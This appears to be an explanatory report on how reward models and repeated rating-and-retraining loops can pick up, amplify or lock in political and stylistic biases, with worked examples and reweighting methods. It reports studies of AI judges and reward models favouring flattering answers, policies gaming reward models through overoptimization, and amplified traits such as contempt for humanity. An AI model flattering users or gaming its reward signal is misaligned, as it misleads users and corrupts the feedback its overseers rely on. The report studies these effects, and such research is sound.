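Two public reward models, one built on Llama and the other on Gemma, still differed markedly after training on more than 630,000 comparisons. Their developers used a training method designed to preserve the original model's language ability, which may also preserve its biases.

The reverse comparison kept the same base model (the language model underneath the reward model) and switched between the two collections of preference data. This made little difference, so the choice of base model mattered more in this test than the choice of preference data.

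But both collections are general-purpose, and nobody had selected them for their stance on relationships or achievement. The result shows that ordinary preference data change such a bias very little, probably because comparisons of recipes or computer code rarely bear on whether love is better than freedom. Heavily one-sided ratings might still have a larger effect.

#### The same question for politics

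Fulay and colleagues found a pattern for politics similar to the one for agency and communion. They trained reward models from three sizes of Pythia, an open language model, on four datasets of true and false statements. These models had never learned from human preferences. The team also removed the political content it found in the datasets, which made up about 2 percent of one and less than 1 percent of the others. In 11 of the 12 combinations of model and dataset, the reward models still scored left-leaning statements higher on average than right-leaning ones.

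Writing style could have caused this political lean if, for example, false statements and right-leaning statements both used more negative words. To check, the researchers trained a simple model whose only input was short sequences of words. It reproduced the lean on one of the four datasets, so style probably explains only part of the result.

Another possible explanation for the lean is that left-leaning statements are more accurate on some scientific questions. But the lean was strongest on labor unions, where disagreement is less about facts, and much weaker on climate change. Fulay and colleagues did not settle on a cause.

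Pretraining is a plausible source. Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025) found in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?* that the training data of open language models leans left overall. The positions in the data correlated strongly with those in the models' answers, and in most cases they already did before post-training. But Fulay and colleagues cite earlier research in which base models started further to the right and moved left during fine-tuning. Both stages may contribute, but nobody has measured how much each contributes to a reward model's political views.

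A bias in the base model can also affect the assistant twice, through the reward model and through the base policy. Suppose the ratings are balanced, but the base policy writes side A's answer 60 percent of the time, and a reward model built from the same language model has inherited a reward gap of 0.3 in favor of A. By the exponential formula, at β = 3 the trained policy will write A's answer 79 percent of the time. Someone who compared the assistant before and after training would probably blame the ratings for the increase.

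### When ratings change views

A reward model can learn to take sides from ratings only if the answers people compare take different sides. *What's In My Human Feedback?* (Movva, Milli and colleagues, 2025) introduces a method that finds how paired answers in a dataset differ, then estimates which differences predict people's choices. In the PRISM dataset, the answers differed mostly in style, tone and whether they engaged with the question. Even on abortion, the main difference was whether they gave real information or declined to give any.

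The answers in Community Alignment, which came from a model prompted for diverse values, differed more in content. Emphasizing sustainability lowered an answer's chance of being chosen by 34 percentage points. A reward model trained on these choices might learn to give lower scores to green advice, whereas the models that Fulay and colleagues tested favored left-leaning views on climate change. The advice concerned everyday choices rather than climate policy, but the example shows that human ratings don't necessarily push a reward model to the left.

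In *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) measured how much preference data change an assistant's positions. They asked models 550 questions about contested subjects at different points in training. The models acquired most of their positions early, while learning to imitate example answers. Later training on two popular preference datasets changed these positions much less, apparently because the preferred and rejected answers in a pair seldom expressed different positions on the issue.

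Bhatia and colleagues describe these later changes as minimal, but some were not that small. When they trained an assistant against a reward model built from UltraFeedback, one of the two datasets, the share of supportive answers rose by 5 percentage points on abortion, 11 on immigration and 20 on climate change.

They also created 9,453 pairs of answers with opposite positions, and always marked the same position as preferred. Direct preference optimization then raised the assistants' support for immigration by 53 points, while reinforcement learning with a reward model changed it by no more than 2 points. The researchers attribute the small change to the penalty for moving away from the starting policy, and found that a weaker penalty allowed larger changes. They measured only the assistants' answers, so the reward model may have learned the preferred position while the penalty kept the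 policy from adopting it.

#### Different raters, same answers

Another way to isolate the effect of ratings is to have different groups rate the same answers. For *Operationalizing Pluralistic Values in Large Language Model Alignment Reveals Trade-offs*, Ali, Zhao and colleagues (2025) recruited 1,095 people in the United States and Germany to rate answers to prompts about gender. They trained separate models on equal numbers of ratings from each group. Models trained on liberals' ratings scored 5.0 percentage points better on emotional awareness than models trained on conservatives' ratings. Training on women's ratings instead of men's improved the toxicity results by 3.4 points.

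Who rates the answers therefore affects the resulting model. But the researchers measured the assistants' tone, not their opinions, and trained them directly, without a reward model.

A small experiment tested whether a language model could learn a country's opinions from ratings of conversations about other things. The researchers took PRISM ratings of everyday conversations from people in the United States, the United Kingdom, Chile and Mexico. They trained one copy of a small language model for each country, using about 600 pairs from that country, then asked all four copies international survey questions.

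No copy matched its own country's opinions reliably better than it matched those of the other countries. The American and British copies did slightly better on their own country and the Chilean and Mexican copies slightly worse, but all the differences were within the margin of error. All four were closer to American and British opinion, which suggests that the base model's views dominated.

This is weak evidence that such transfer does not happen, because the model had only half a billion parameters and 600 pairs is very little data. Like Ali and colleagues, the researchers trained the assistants directly, so the result may not apply to reward models.

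Views can spread between topics when the training data are more consistent. Graham, Stevinson and Barsheshat (2026), in *Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology*, fine-tuned GPT-4.1 on 200 economics answers with a free-market slant. Its answers on other topics, such as criminal justice and the environment, then moved to the right. Training on left-leaning economics answers moved them to the left. Training on 100 answers that favored country music raised the score on a test of hard-right views from 0.09 to 0.65, on a scale from 0 to 1.

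These models learned by imitating complete answers that all had the same slant. Ratings of everyday conversations contain, at most, faint traces of the raters' politics. The two results are compatible if views spread only when the slant is strong enough.

### How training can exaggerate faint patterns

Weak patterns in preference data would matter more if reward models amplified them. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) tested for this with five features of answers: length, list formatting, jargon, vagueness and sycophancy. For each feature, they used a language model to rewrite answers to 100 questions so that the two versions of each answer differed mainly in that feature. They then compared four reward models' choices between the versions with the majority choice of three people.

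The reward models disagreed with the human majority on 39.4 percent of the pairs. On average, the amount of a feature had a weak negative correlation with people's choices (−0.12) and a moderate positive correlation with the models' (+0.36).

The paper traces this partly to imbalances in the Skywork data, which all four models had learned from. In a sample of 2,500 comparisons, raters chose the answer with jargon 54.4 percent of the time when the other had none, and the answer formatted as a list 65.5 percent of the time when the other was not.

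How much the models exaggerated these patterns is harder to tell, because the study counts how often a model scores one version higher, not by how much. A reward model that had learned the 54.4 percent figure perfectly would score the jargon answer only 0.18 points higher, but it would do so every time, and so would seem to have an absolute preference for jargon.

Better evidence of a problem is that the models tended to favor these features, while people tended to dislike them when little else differed between the answers. The models may have learned to reward jargon that merely accompanied better answers in the original data. The base models could also have contributed, but the study did not separate their influence from that of the ratings.

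#### Teaching with counterexamples

The team's remedy was counterfactual data augmentation. They took pairs in which neither answer had the unwanted feature, rewrote the rejected answer to include it, and kept the original winner, so the answer with the feature always lost. Further training on these pairs reduced the models' disagreement with the human majority from 39.4 to 32.5 percent. The average difference between how often models and people favored the altered answers fell from 20.5 to 10.0 percentage points. Scores on a general test of reward models barely changed.

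The extra training reduced disagreement between the models and people by 22.8 points for vagueness and 17.1 for jargon, but only 3.4 for length. For sycophancy, disagreement rose from 40.6 to 44.4 percent, because the models already favored flattering answers less often than people did and the training widened that gap. A developer who wants less flattery than users would choose might consider this a success, so human approval has limits as a standard.

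The method would be harder to apply to political views. Adding jargon to a rejected answer doesn't improve it, so the developer can safely mark the new version as the loser. But if a developer rewrote rejected answers to lean left and always marked them as losers, the reward model could learn to favor the right. The developer would need matching examples for both sides and would have to decide how much of a lean to remove. Bharadwaj and colleagues did not test political features.

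### The missing measurement for users' ratings

Most public reward models learn from comparisons made by annotators or other AI models, so their leanings are weak evidence about feedback loops involving users. AI judges can introduce their own biases. Bharadwaj and colleagues also tested three commercial language models as judges, and the models favored the flattering version of an answer about 75 to 85 percent of the time, while people favored it roughly 50 percent of the time. A reward model trained on such judgments could acquire a bias toward agreement that no user had expressed.

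Companies' own reward models would be more informative, but outsiders can rarely examine them. In 2025, Christian, Kirk and colleagues noted that no major laboratory had openly released one.

No published study appears to have measured the political or moral opinions of a reward model trained on deployed users' ratings. The closest work is *WildReward*, which is trained on the follow-up messages of real chatbot users. Its developers noticed that some users reacted negatively when the chatbot correctly refused a sensitive request, and treated these reactions as noise.

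Visitors to Chatbot Arena seem to share this dislike. Movva and colleagues found that refusing a request lowered an answer's chance of winning there by 31 percentage points, the largest effect they report for that dataset. Crowdworkers for HH-RLHF, however, tended to reject answers that went along with violent or illegal requests. A reward model trained on users' reactions might therefore favor answers that take a position over answers that decline to. It is unknown whether it would also favor one side of an issue.

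The conversations behind *WildReward* are public, so outside researchers could test this by training two reward models from the same base model, one with the users' real feedback and one with the same feedback shuffled at random among the answers. Both models would score matched political answers, once for a user who supports the position and once for a user who opposes it. Any lean in both models would come from something other than users' judgments, most likely the base model. A consistent difference between the two would show what those judgments had added.

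## What happens when rating and retraining repeat

In the first round of the worked example, users on side A supplied three quarters of the ratings, their side's answer won 65 percent of the comparisons, and the reward model scored that answer 0.62 higher than the other side's. If the developer repeats the round with the same users, the assistant may stay where the first round left it or move almost entirely to side A, depending largely on which policy the developer trains next.

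### Continuing or starting over

The exponential formula implies that each round of training multiplies the odds of A's answer by exp(β × gap). With β = 1 and a gap of 0.62, the factor is about 1.86. The base policy gives the two answers equally often, so the odds start at 1. After one round they are 1.86, and the policy gives A's answer 65 percent of the time.

Users then rate the new policy's answers, and the developer fits a new reward model. If users judge the answers as before, the gap is again 0.62. Training the latest policy on this gap raises the odds to 3.45, or a share of 77.5 percent. Training the original policy on it instead gives 65 percent, as in the first round.

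| Rounds of training | A's share, continuing from the latest policy | A's share, restarting from the original | Pairs that set A against B, if continuing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 1 | 65% | 65% | 46% |
| 2 | 77.5% | 65% | 35% |
| 3 | 86% | 65% | 23% |
| 5 | 96% | 65% | 8% |

Three continued rounds at β = 1 have the same effect as one round at β = 3, which also gave 86 percent. Restarting keeps the bias from compounding but does not remove it, since an evenly split public still gets A's answer 65 percent of the time.

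Agreement bias compounds in the same way. If every prompt reveals the user's side, the gap is 1.39 in favor of that side. The policy then agrees with users 80 percent of the time after one round and 94 percent after two, unless the developer restarts.

These figures assume that training reaches the exact optimum, no other reward opposes this one, each side keeps supplying the same share of ratings, and users keep judging the two answers as they did at first. They also assume that the penalty for straying compares each new policy with the one it started from. If the penalty always compares with the original policy, the optimum is 65 percent wherever training begins.

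Filtered exposure does not change the gap in this example, because the Bradley-Terry formula uses only how often A's answer wins when both answers appear. But it does make pairs containing both answers rarer, as the last column of the table shows. If the developer collected 1,000 pairs per round, about eight in the tenth round would compare A with B. The new reward model's scores for side B would then depend on very few judgments.

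Restarting also doesn't protect against changes in the raters. Suppose exposure hardens everyone's views, so that users pick their own side's answer 85 percent of the time instead of 80. A's answer then wins 67.5 percent of the comparisons, and the restarted policy comes to give it 67.5 percent of the time. Even if users always picked their own side, this figure would stop at 75 percent, side A's share of the ratings. If B-side users stopped using the assistant, that share would rise, and the policy would give A's answer more often.

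### When users' choices become the training data

In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences*, Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues (2024) proved a general version of this arithmetic. They modeled image generators that offer users K candidates, where the developer trains the next generator to imitate the images users pick. As K grows, the effect of t rounds approaches that of one round of RLHF at t times the strength, even though the process needs no reward model.

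The drift is slower with fewer candidate answers. If users of the invented assistant chose between two answers and the developer trained only on the winners, A's share would be 57.5 percent after one round and 65 percent after two.

Starting again from the original model would not help in this loop, because the drift is already in the picks. Any model that imitates the picks perfectly will give A's answer as often as it appears among them. Restarting works only if the developer applies a reward to the original policy.

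Adding data from outside the loop does help. Suppose half of every training set came from a fixed source split evenly between the two sides, and the other half followed the exponential formula at β = 1. A's share would settle at about 63 percent instead of approaching 100. If only a tenth came from the fixed source, the share would settle at about 90 percent. *Convergence and Stability Analysis of Self-Consuming Generative Models with Heterogeneous Human Curation* (2025) extends the analysis to users who disagree with one another, and fixed reference data again stabilize the loop.

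Ferbach and colleagues assume that users' preferences never change. In *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (Wei, Xie and colleagues, 2026), the simulated users' preferences move part of the way toward the average of the model's current output after every round.

If the developer trains only on users' picks, the system has one end state for each kind of output, in which the model produces only that kind and users want only that. Any kind that starts with a large enough lead takes over. If the developer mixes in enough reference data, the system reaches the same end state from any starting point.

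The proof is a poor guide to how much original data is enough. In one experiment, an image generator served simulated users who at first wanted only airplanes, and airplanes rose from about 10 percent of its images to over 95 percent in 20 rounds. When 90 percent of each training set came from the original photo collection, all ten categories stayed close to equal. Yet at the experiment's settings, the proof's condition would require users' picks to make up less than one ten-billionth of the data. When half of the data came from the collection, four categories that users had not favored each fell to between 6 and 8 percent.

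The experiment also shows little about how changing preferences affect the model. The simulated users started with a complete preference for airplanes and moved only 1 percent of the way toward the model's output each round. The model still locked in when Wei and colleagues varied that rate, so selection alone was apparently enough to cause lock-in. The trials on people give mixed support to the assumption that users drift toward the model's output, since ordinary conversations with a chatbot sometimes brought opposing users closer together.

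### Counting one's own belief twice

Users' views might move toward a language model's because users mistake it for an independent source. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (Qiu, He and colleagues, 2025) models this mistake. In this account, a language model learns what its users believe and repeats it to them. They take it as new evidence and become more confident, and the language model then learns from their increased confidence.

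In the mathematical version, N − 1 users and one language model estimate the same unknown number. At every step, each user takes a fresh measurement with random error. A user's private belief is the average of their own measurements. Their aggregate belief also includes what the language model last told them, and the language model's aggregate belief includes what all the users told it. Confidence follows the rule

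qᵢ(t + 1) = pᵢ(t + 1) + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ · qⱼ(t)

Here pᵢ is participant i's confidence from measurements, qᵢ is their total confidence, and wᵢⱼ is the weight they give to participant j. Confidence means precision, or one divided by the variance. The language model's weight on each user, λ₁, represents how strongly it learns from their preferences, and each user's weight on the language model is λ₂. Users do not exchange views with one another.

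Each time confidence passes from the users to the language model and back, it is multiplied by (N − 1)λ₁λ₂. With 100 users and both weights at 0.09, this factor is 0.81, so the confidence shrinks with each round trip and aggregate beliefs approach the truth. With both weights at 0.11, the factor is 1.21. After 50 round trips, this confidence has grown almost 14,000-fold, while the confidence from measurements has grown only in proportion to their number. New measurements then hardly change the group's beliefs, which stay close to where early errors put them.

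The threshold is therefore (N − 1)λ₁λ₂ = 1. Qiu and colleagues prove that above it, the group has zero probability of converging to the truth. All 15 simulations with a factor of 1.1 settled on a wrong value.

The paper uses the symbol for private beliefs in the theorem, but the theorem cannot hold for them. A private belief is an average of independent measurements, so it approaches the truth regardless of the language model's output. The proof in the appendix is about aggregate beliefs, and the theorem makes sense if it refers to those.

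"False" here also means only "not exactly true". The theorem doesn't establish how far from the truth the group will end up. Since the users' errors are random and have no consistent direction, a large group might settle on an estimate that is nearly right. It is more worrying that its members would be almost certain of the estimate and could no longer correct it.

With millions of users, the threshold seems easy to pass only if λ₁ stays the same as the group grows. Qiu and colleagues note that people tend to give each member of a larger group less weight. If the language model averaged its users' beliefs, giving each a weight of 1/(N − 1), the condition for lock-in would become λ₂ > 1. Users would then have to trust the language model more than themselves, which is a much stronger requirement.

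The model includes no ratings or selection of answers, and it concerns a quantity with a correct value, which a dispute about abortion may not have. It explains how a group could become uniform and overconfident, but it does not predict which side the group will settle on, because that depends on chance errors at the start. In the worked example, however, the lean comes from who supplies the ratings.

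### One hundred simulated users

Qiu and colleagues next simulated the process in ordinary language. Copies of GPT-4.1 Nano, a small OpenAI model, played 100 people and an authority they consulted. The four topics came from a Reddit debating forum and included whether population decline is good for future generations and whether the judge Ruth Bader Ginsburg failed her own ideals by not retiring.

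In every round, each simulated person stated a belief and consulted the authority, whose prompt contained beliefs from the group. The person then updated their belief. A larger model scored all the statements from 0 to 1, with an extreme position at each end.

On all four topics, opinions that started out spread along the scale converged near one end, at about 0.1 or 0.9. On Ginsburg, the average opinion moved from about 0.5 to about 0.9 over 200 rounds. Qiu and colleagues report that convergence on an extreme was robust across eight runs.

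Some of this follows from the instructions. The prompts described the authority to the simulated people as having expertise, assigned them a level of trust in it, such as "moderately high", and required them to take an unambiguous stance in fewer than ten words without calling the issue complex. The authority had to choose its answer from beliefs already in the group, so opinions could disappear, but it was not supposed to add new ones.

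GPT-4.1 Nano's own opinions could also explain the result. The same model played everyone, so if it already favors one view of Ginsburg, repeated questioning might bring out that view without any feedback. A comparison run in which the authority never saw the group's beliefs would help test this. The simulation also involved no retraining, since the authority read the group's beliefs in its prompt. It shows that such a loop can produce uniform opinions among language models, but it is weak evidence about people.

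### A year of ChatGPT conversations

Qiu and colleagues looked for signs of lock-in among real users in WildChat, a public collection of conversations from a website that gave free access to OpenAI's models. The data cover 837,989 conversations between 167,062 users and versions of GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4 over twelve months. The researchers removed 97,809 conversations that seemed to come from automated programs.

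A language model listed the concepts in each conversation, and an algorithm arranged about 5.4 million of them in a tree, with related concepts on nearby branches. Another model picked out the 2.5 percent most concerned with morality, politics or religion. The main measure of diversity depends on the size of the smallest branch that contains two random concepts from users' messages. Diversity is close to 1 if this branch is usually large, which means people are discussing unrelated things, and 0 if everyone discusses the same thing.

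The first test was whether the diversity of value-laden concepts in users' messages fell over the year. It fell for GPT-4 and rose for GPT-3.5-turbo, and both trends were statistically significant. Some specialized work may have moved from one model to the other, but Qiu and colleagues point out that this would not explain the large difference in value-laden concepts.

The second test checked whether the trend bent on the dates when the website switched to a new version of a model. Most outside influences change gradually, so a sudden bend would suggest that the new version caused it. On the main measure, the trend turned downward at all three switches with enough data. Other measures mostly showed the same pattern, although at one switch a different measure of value-laden topics turned upward (p = 0.06).

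A third test followed individual heavy users to check whether the bends only reflected a change in who was using the site. It controlled for date, language, conversation length and other factors. On the main measure, each version switch was associated with lower diversity, but the estimate came from only 181 users and fell just short of statistical significance (p = 0.07). All six measures declined, two of them significantly.

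#### Topics are not opinions

Even a clear fall in this measure would not show that people's views had become more alike, because the list of concepts records what a conversation is about rather than the positions people take. A message defending abortion rights and one attacking them may yield almost the same list. If users who had been asking about religion, taxes and war all began arguing about abortion, diversity would fall even if their opinions stayed just as divided. A whole population could also change its mind about abortion without affecting the measure.

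A reward model learns little about subjects that people stop raising, so the topics still matter for preference data. But they do not show which side the ratings favor.

#### Other explanations for the bends

A new version differs from the old one in many ways besides its training on recent human data. It may be better at certain tasks, refuse different requests, or attract new users who want to try it. The third test makes brief curiosity a less likely explanation, but it cannot separate the effects of users' feedback from those of any other lasting change in the model.

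Other events, such as an election or a war, can also change a trend by dominating conversations within days. There were only three switches, so a single event that coincided with one could account for much of the pattern. The GPT-4 data also have a four-month gap. Qiu and colleagues do not know whether OpenAI trained its models on these conversations. They assume that WildChat's users resemble ChatGPT's users in general, which is uncertain, since people may have chosen WildChat because it was free.

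They describe the evidence as early and say they are not certain why diversity dropped. The company that runs the assistant could get stronger evidence by switching a random half of its users to the new version and comparing the two groups. To study opinions, it would also have to classify the positions people take on each subject.

### Models trained on their own answers

Lock-in also requires successive versions of the model to preserve or strengthen what they learned from earlier ones. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether they do. (An idempotent operation has no further effect when repeated.) They gave a model a trait, had it generate text, trained the next model on that text, and repeated the cycle. They tried seven traits, including flattery, contempt for humanity, superstitious optimism and pessimism about the chipmaker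 Nvidia's shares.

Another model scored the strength of each trait from 1 to 100. The researchers counted a trait as amplified if its score in the fourth cycle or later was at least 15 points higher than the first trained model's score.

Models that learned from documents written by their predecessors amplified a trait in 12 of 270 trials. Amplification was also rare, and very fragile, when models learned from chat answers. In one setup, a model that started with 24 examples of superstitious optimism became steadily more superstitious, while one that started with 26 lost the trait almost completely. Repeating successful chat trials with new random choices reproduced the amplification in 43 of 170 attempts, but in only one of 170 when the first model was also retrained. Most models kept the trait at about the same level or gradually lost it.

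The results were different for preference training, in which the researchers used direct preference optimization and always marked the latest model's answers as preferred and the original model's as rejected. Traits grew stronger across a wide range of settings when each cycle continued from the latest model, in some cases until they could hardly become more extreme. When each cycle restarted from the original model, traits mostly persisted or faded. The one exception combined a large dataset with a constant learning rate, and traits in that setup stopped growing stronger after the second cycle.

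This is roughly the contrast between the two middle columns of the worked example's table. Amplification required both a consistent preference and continued training from the latest model, which carried the earlier changes forward. When the researchers repeatedly trained one model on its own documents without expressing any preference, they found no amplification.

Roe and colleagues set these preferences themselves, without user ratings, and always marked the newer answer as preferred. Real comparisons are less one-sided. For example, Meta's reward model preferred successful new versions of the chat characters at most 65 percent of the time. A weaker preference should amplify a trait more slowly, and the trait might stop growing if users turned against its extreme forms. The experiments cannot show at what point that would happen.

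The researchers tested flattery only in the chat-answer trials, so they did not measure whether continued preference training would amplify it. None of the traits was a political position, though the researchers cite an earlier experiment in which GPT-2, a small model from 2019, became more politically biased as it trained on its own articles. The datasets were small, with only 12 test questions per trait.

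Amplified traits often damaged the answers. Some models eventually produced almost nothing but lucky emojis, which any developer would notice. Continued preference training did less damage, and the answers stayed fairly coherent even as their sentences became very short. A developer who checked only whether answers made sense could therefore miss a trait that had been growing for several cycles.

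### Whether retraining settles down

Performative prediction, a theory from 2020, deals with models whose use changes the data that later models learn from. If a bank's credit model denies loans to certain people, for example, the bank never sees whether they would have repaid. A model is performatively stable if retraining on the data it produces would give the same model. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) describes such models as the fixed points of retraining.

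Retraining reaches a stable model if the data do not react too strongly. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) states the standard condition as

ε · β / γ < 1

ε is how far the data move when the model changes by a given amount. β is how sharply the slope of the training penalty responds to changes in the data or the model, and is unrelated to the strength of optimization. γ is how strongly the penalty curves around its minimum. Each round multiplies the remaining distance to the stable model by at most εβ/γ, so a ratio of 0.5 at least halves the distance.

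*Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF* (Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi, 2025) applies the theory to reward models. The standard guarantee generally fails for the loop of rating and retraining, because a small change in scores can produce a large change in the policy and therefore in the data. The loop could therefore diverge, though it won't necessarily do so. *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) gives methods for finding stable models without assuming that the data change smoothly, but developers would have to use them instead of ordinary retraining.

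A stable reward model can still be biased. In the worked example, a developer who restarts from the original policy gets a gap of 0.62 in every round, so the reward model is stable but keeps its full lean toward side A. *Retraining Seeks Stable Signals* (2026) distinguishes stability from performative optimality, meaning the lowest possible error on the data that the model's own use produces. Even a reward model that is optimal in this sense would only predict the incoming ratings as accurately as possible, however lopsided they are.

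### What to carry from one round to the next

Wolf and colleagues also ran the loop with simulated ratings, to study overoptimization. This happens when a policy earns ever higher scores from the reward model while its answers get worse by the standard the reward model was supposed to learn. A reward model with seven billion parameters stood in for the human raters and supplied this standard. They trained much smaller reward models on its choices and used a small language model as the policy. Each of the four rounds added comparisons on 1,000 prompts.

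Repeating the rating and retraining reduced overoptimization. In the first round, strong optimization eventually pushed the policy's true score below zero. In later rounds, the small reward models trained on the kinds of answers that earlier models had scored too highly, and their scores came closer to the simulated raters' judgments. Most of the improvement came within three rounds, and some overoptimization remained after the fourth.

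Training each new reward model on the comparisons from all rounds so far gave the best results. Using only the latest comparisons worked less well, as did using a fixed-size sample from all rounds. Averaging the old and new reward models helped little when the models were small, but more when they were larger.

Restarting the policy from its original version was the most reliable choice here too. Policies that continued from the previous round often failed to recover from an early mistake, and their average true score never rose above zero in the third and fourth rounds. Starting each round partway between the old and new policies led to steady improvement but did not match a full restart. However, a developer who restarts discards anything useful the policy had learned and has to train it again.

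In the worked example, pooling data from all rounds would preserve comparisons that a continuing policy makes scarce. With 1,000 pairs per round, the fourth round would contain about 230 that set A against B, while all four rounds together would contain about 1,540. Using the larger set would reduce the typical error in the estimated gap from about 0.14 to 0.05. But if users had changed their minds between rounds, the older comparisons would delay the reward model's response, whether the change was a harmful drift in their views or a correction.

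The simulated raters in these experiments had fixed preferences, which Wolf and colleagues treated as correct by definition. Repeated rounds brought the reward models closer to those preferences, which is an improvement only to the extent that the preferences are worth copying.

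## Whether reweighting the ratings removes the bias

Every comparison in the experiments by Wolf and colleagues received a rating, but users of a real assistant rate only a small part of what they see, and some kinds of user rate more often than others. Pollsters have long corrected for uneven response rates by reweighting. If a sample contains half as many young people as it should, they count each young person's answer twice.

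The same remedy corrects the ratings in the worked example. Suppose 10,000 users see both answers, 6,000 of them on side A and 4,000 on side B, and 10 percent of A-side users and 5 percent of B-side users leave a rating. The developer gets 600 ratings from side A, 480 of them for A's answer, and 200 from side B, 40 of them for A's answer. A's answer wins 520 of the 800 ratings, or 65 percent. But each A-side rating stands for 10 users and each B-side rating for 20. With those weights, A's answer gets 4,800 + 800 = 5,600 of 10,000 votes, or 56 percent, the same share as if everyone had rated.

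### Why the weights work

Each weight is one divided by the propensity, so statisticians call the method inverse propensity weighting. For N users, the estimate is

estimate = (1/N) · Σ oᵢ · yᵢ / pᵢ

Here yᵢ is the choice user i would make if asked (1 for A's answer, 0 for B's), oᵢ is 1 if the user leaves a rating and 0 if not, and pᵢ is the propensity. A user with a propensity of 5 percent contributes nothing 19 times out of 20 and 20 · yᵢ the other time, for an average of yᵢ. Since this holds for every user, the expected value of the estimate is the true average. To train a reward model this way, the developer replaces yᵢ with the training penalty for each rating, so that mistakes on ratings from users who rarely leave them count more.

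Survey statisticians and medical researchers used such weights long before *Recommendations as Treatments* (Schnabel, Swaminathan and colleagues, 2016) brought them to recommender systems. The title comes from an analogy between recommending a film and giving a patient a drug. In both cases, researchers see the outcome only for the people who received the treatment, and those people are rarely typical.

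One of their tests shows how misleading unweighted ratings can be. They filled the gaps in a public collection of film ratings, then hid about 95 percent of the completed table. They made a one-star rating 64 times less likely to stay visible than a four-star one, because people seldom watch and rate films they expect to dislike. They then compared two sets of predictions, one that wrongly gave five stars to some one-star films and another that did so for the same number of four-star films. The true average errors were 0.102 and 0.026 stars. Estimated from the visible ratings without weighting, the errors were 0.011 and 0.173, so the worse predictions looked far better. The weighted estimates were correct on average for both.

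The proof requires the developer to use the correct propensities, none of which can be zero. In practice, the developer has to estimate propensities from recorded facts about users and answers, so the proof also requires that no unrecorded fact influence both whether people rate and what they think.

### Estimating who would have rated

When an advertising system picks ads at random, its operator knows the probability, or propensity, of showing each one. Schnabel and colleagues contrast this with a film service, where users choose what to watch and the company has to estimate the propensities. An AI assistant combines the two situations, since its developer knows the policy's part of the propensity but not the user's.

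Reweighting with bad estimates can overcorrect. If the developer in the worked example thinks B-side users rate 2.5 percent of the time when the true figure is 5 percent, each of their ratings gets a weight of 40. A's answer then wins only 46 percent of the weighted ratings, and the reward model leans toward side B, although most users are on side A.

Researchers disagree about how serious this problem is. Schnabel and colleagues prove that the error depends on how far the ratio of true to estimated propensity is from 1, and argue that propensity estimates only need to be better than assuming everyone is equally likely to rate. In their simulations, weighting was never less accurate than leaving the ratings unweighted, even with poor propensity estimates. Saito (2020), in *Asymmetric Tri-training for Debiasing Missing-Not-At-Random Explicit Feedback*, calls estimating propensities correctly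 "almost impossible" in real systems and finds that the results depend heavily on the choice of propensity model.

Hu, Sun and colleagues (2023), in *Uncertainty Calibration for Counterfactual Propensity Estimation in Recommendation*, suggest checking whether the estimated propensities are calibrated. For example, about 10 percent of the cases with an estimated propensity of 10 percent should have a rating. They found that ordinary estimates on a shopping dataset were badly calibrated, and that correcting them improved the recommender's predictions. But calibration doesn't guarantee that reweighting removes the bias. In the worked example, 800 of 10,000 users rate, so a model that gives everyone a propensity of 8 percent is perfectly calibrated. Its weights are all equal, so A's win rate stays at 65 percent.

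#### When opinion affects who rates

Reweighting is hardest when people's opinions of an answer influence whether they rate it. Suppose B-side users who prefer B's answer rate 4.5 percent of the time, perhaps because they have given up on changing the assistant, while those who prefer A's answer rate 7 percent of the time. The developer knows only that B-side users rate 5 percent of the time on average. Side B still supplies 200 ratings, but 56 of them now favor A's answer, up from 40. With the same weights as before, A's answer wins 59 percent, and the developer can't tell from the data that the correct figure is 56.

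A small random sample of opinions would solve this problem. In an earlier example, half of all users liked an answer, but 80 percent of its ratings were positive because satisfied users were more likely to click. Schnabel and colleagues use Bayes' rule to recover the propensities in such a case:

P(rates | likes it) = P(likes it | rates) · P(rates) / P(likes it)

The developer can get the first two terms on the right, 0.8 and 0.0125, from the logs, but has to get the last term, 0.5, by asking people chosen at random. The formula gives a propensity of 2 percent for satisfied users, and the same calculation gives 0.5 percent for dissatisfied ones. Weighting each thumbs-up by 50 and each thumbs-down by 200 restores the even split.

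*Recommendations as Treatments* reports real-world results that fit this reasoning. On more than 300,000 ratings of songs that Yahoo users had chosen themselves, weighting cut the mean squared error in predicting ratings of randomly chosen songs from 1.89 to 0.99. The researchers estimated the propensities using 5 percent of the random ratings, which they had set aside. They also asked 290 people to shop for a coat online and rate some of the coats they had looked at. For this dataset, they estimated propensities only from characteristics of the shoppers and coats, and the error on randomly chosen coats fell from 1.20 to 1.09. The datasets differ in other ways, but weighting helped more where the researchers used random ratings to estimate the propensities.

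Without such a sample, developers can correct only for influences they have recorded. *Aligning Language Models with Observational Data* describes DeconfoundLM, a method that subtracts the effect of known confounders from the reward. It did well in simulations, but a company that doesn't know its users' politics can't use it to correct for them.

Research on search engines has found another limit. According to *Reaching the End of Unbiasedness* (2022), the standard click corrections can be unbiased only if the chance of a click is a linear function of the result's relevance. Ratings of assistants may not meet this condition. If people often give a thumbs-up when delighted but almost never when mildly pleased, an answer that delights a few people could collect more thumbs-ups than one that many people find fairly good. Dividing by an average rating rate would not fix this.

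### Rare answers and huge weights

In the worked example, everyone sees both answers. More often, a developer has ratings of an old policy's answers and wants to know how users would judge a new policy's. The developer then weights each rating by the new policy's probability of writing that answer divided by the old policy's. *Double Clipping* (2023) states that this works only if the old policy had some chance of writing every answer the new one might write.

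A language model gives almost any text some tiny probability, so the condition usually holds on paper. The trouble is the size of the weights. Suppose the old policy gives A's answer 96 percent of the time, as it did after five continued rounds of training, and the new one would give each answer half the time. A rating of B's answer gets a weight of 0.5/0.04 = 12.5 and a rating of A's answer a weight of about 0.52. A common approximation for how much information weighted data contain is the effective sample size:

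effective sample size = (Σ wᵢ)² / Σ wᵢ²

By this formula, 1,000 ratings from the old policy are equivalent to about 150 unweighted ones. After ten rounds, the old policy gives B's answer only 0.2 percent of the time, so two ratings of B's answer carry as much total weight as 998 ratings of A's. The 1,000 ratings are then equivalent to about 8 unweighted ones.

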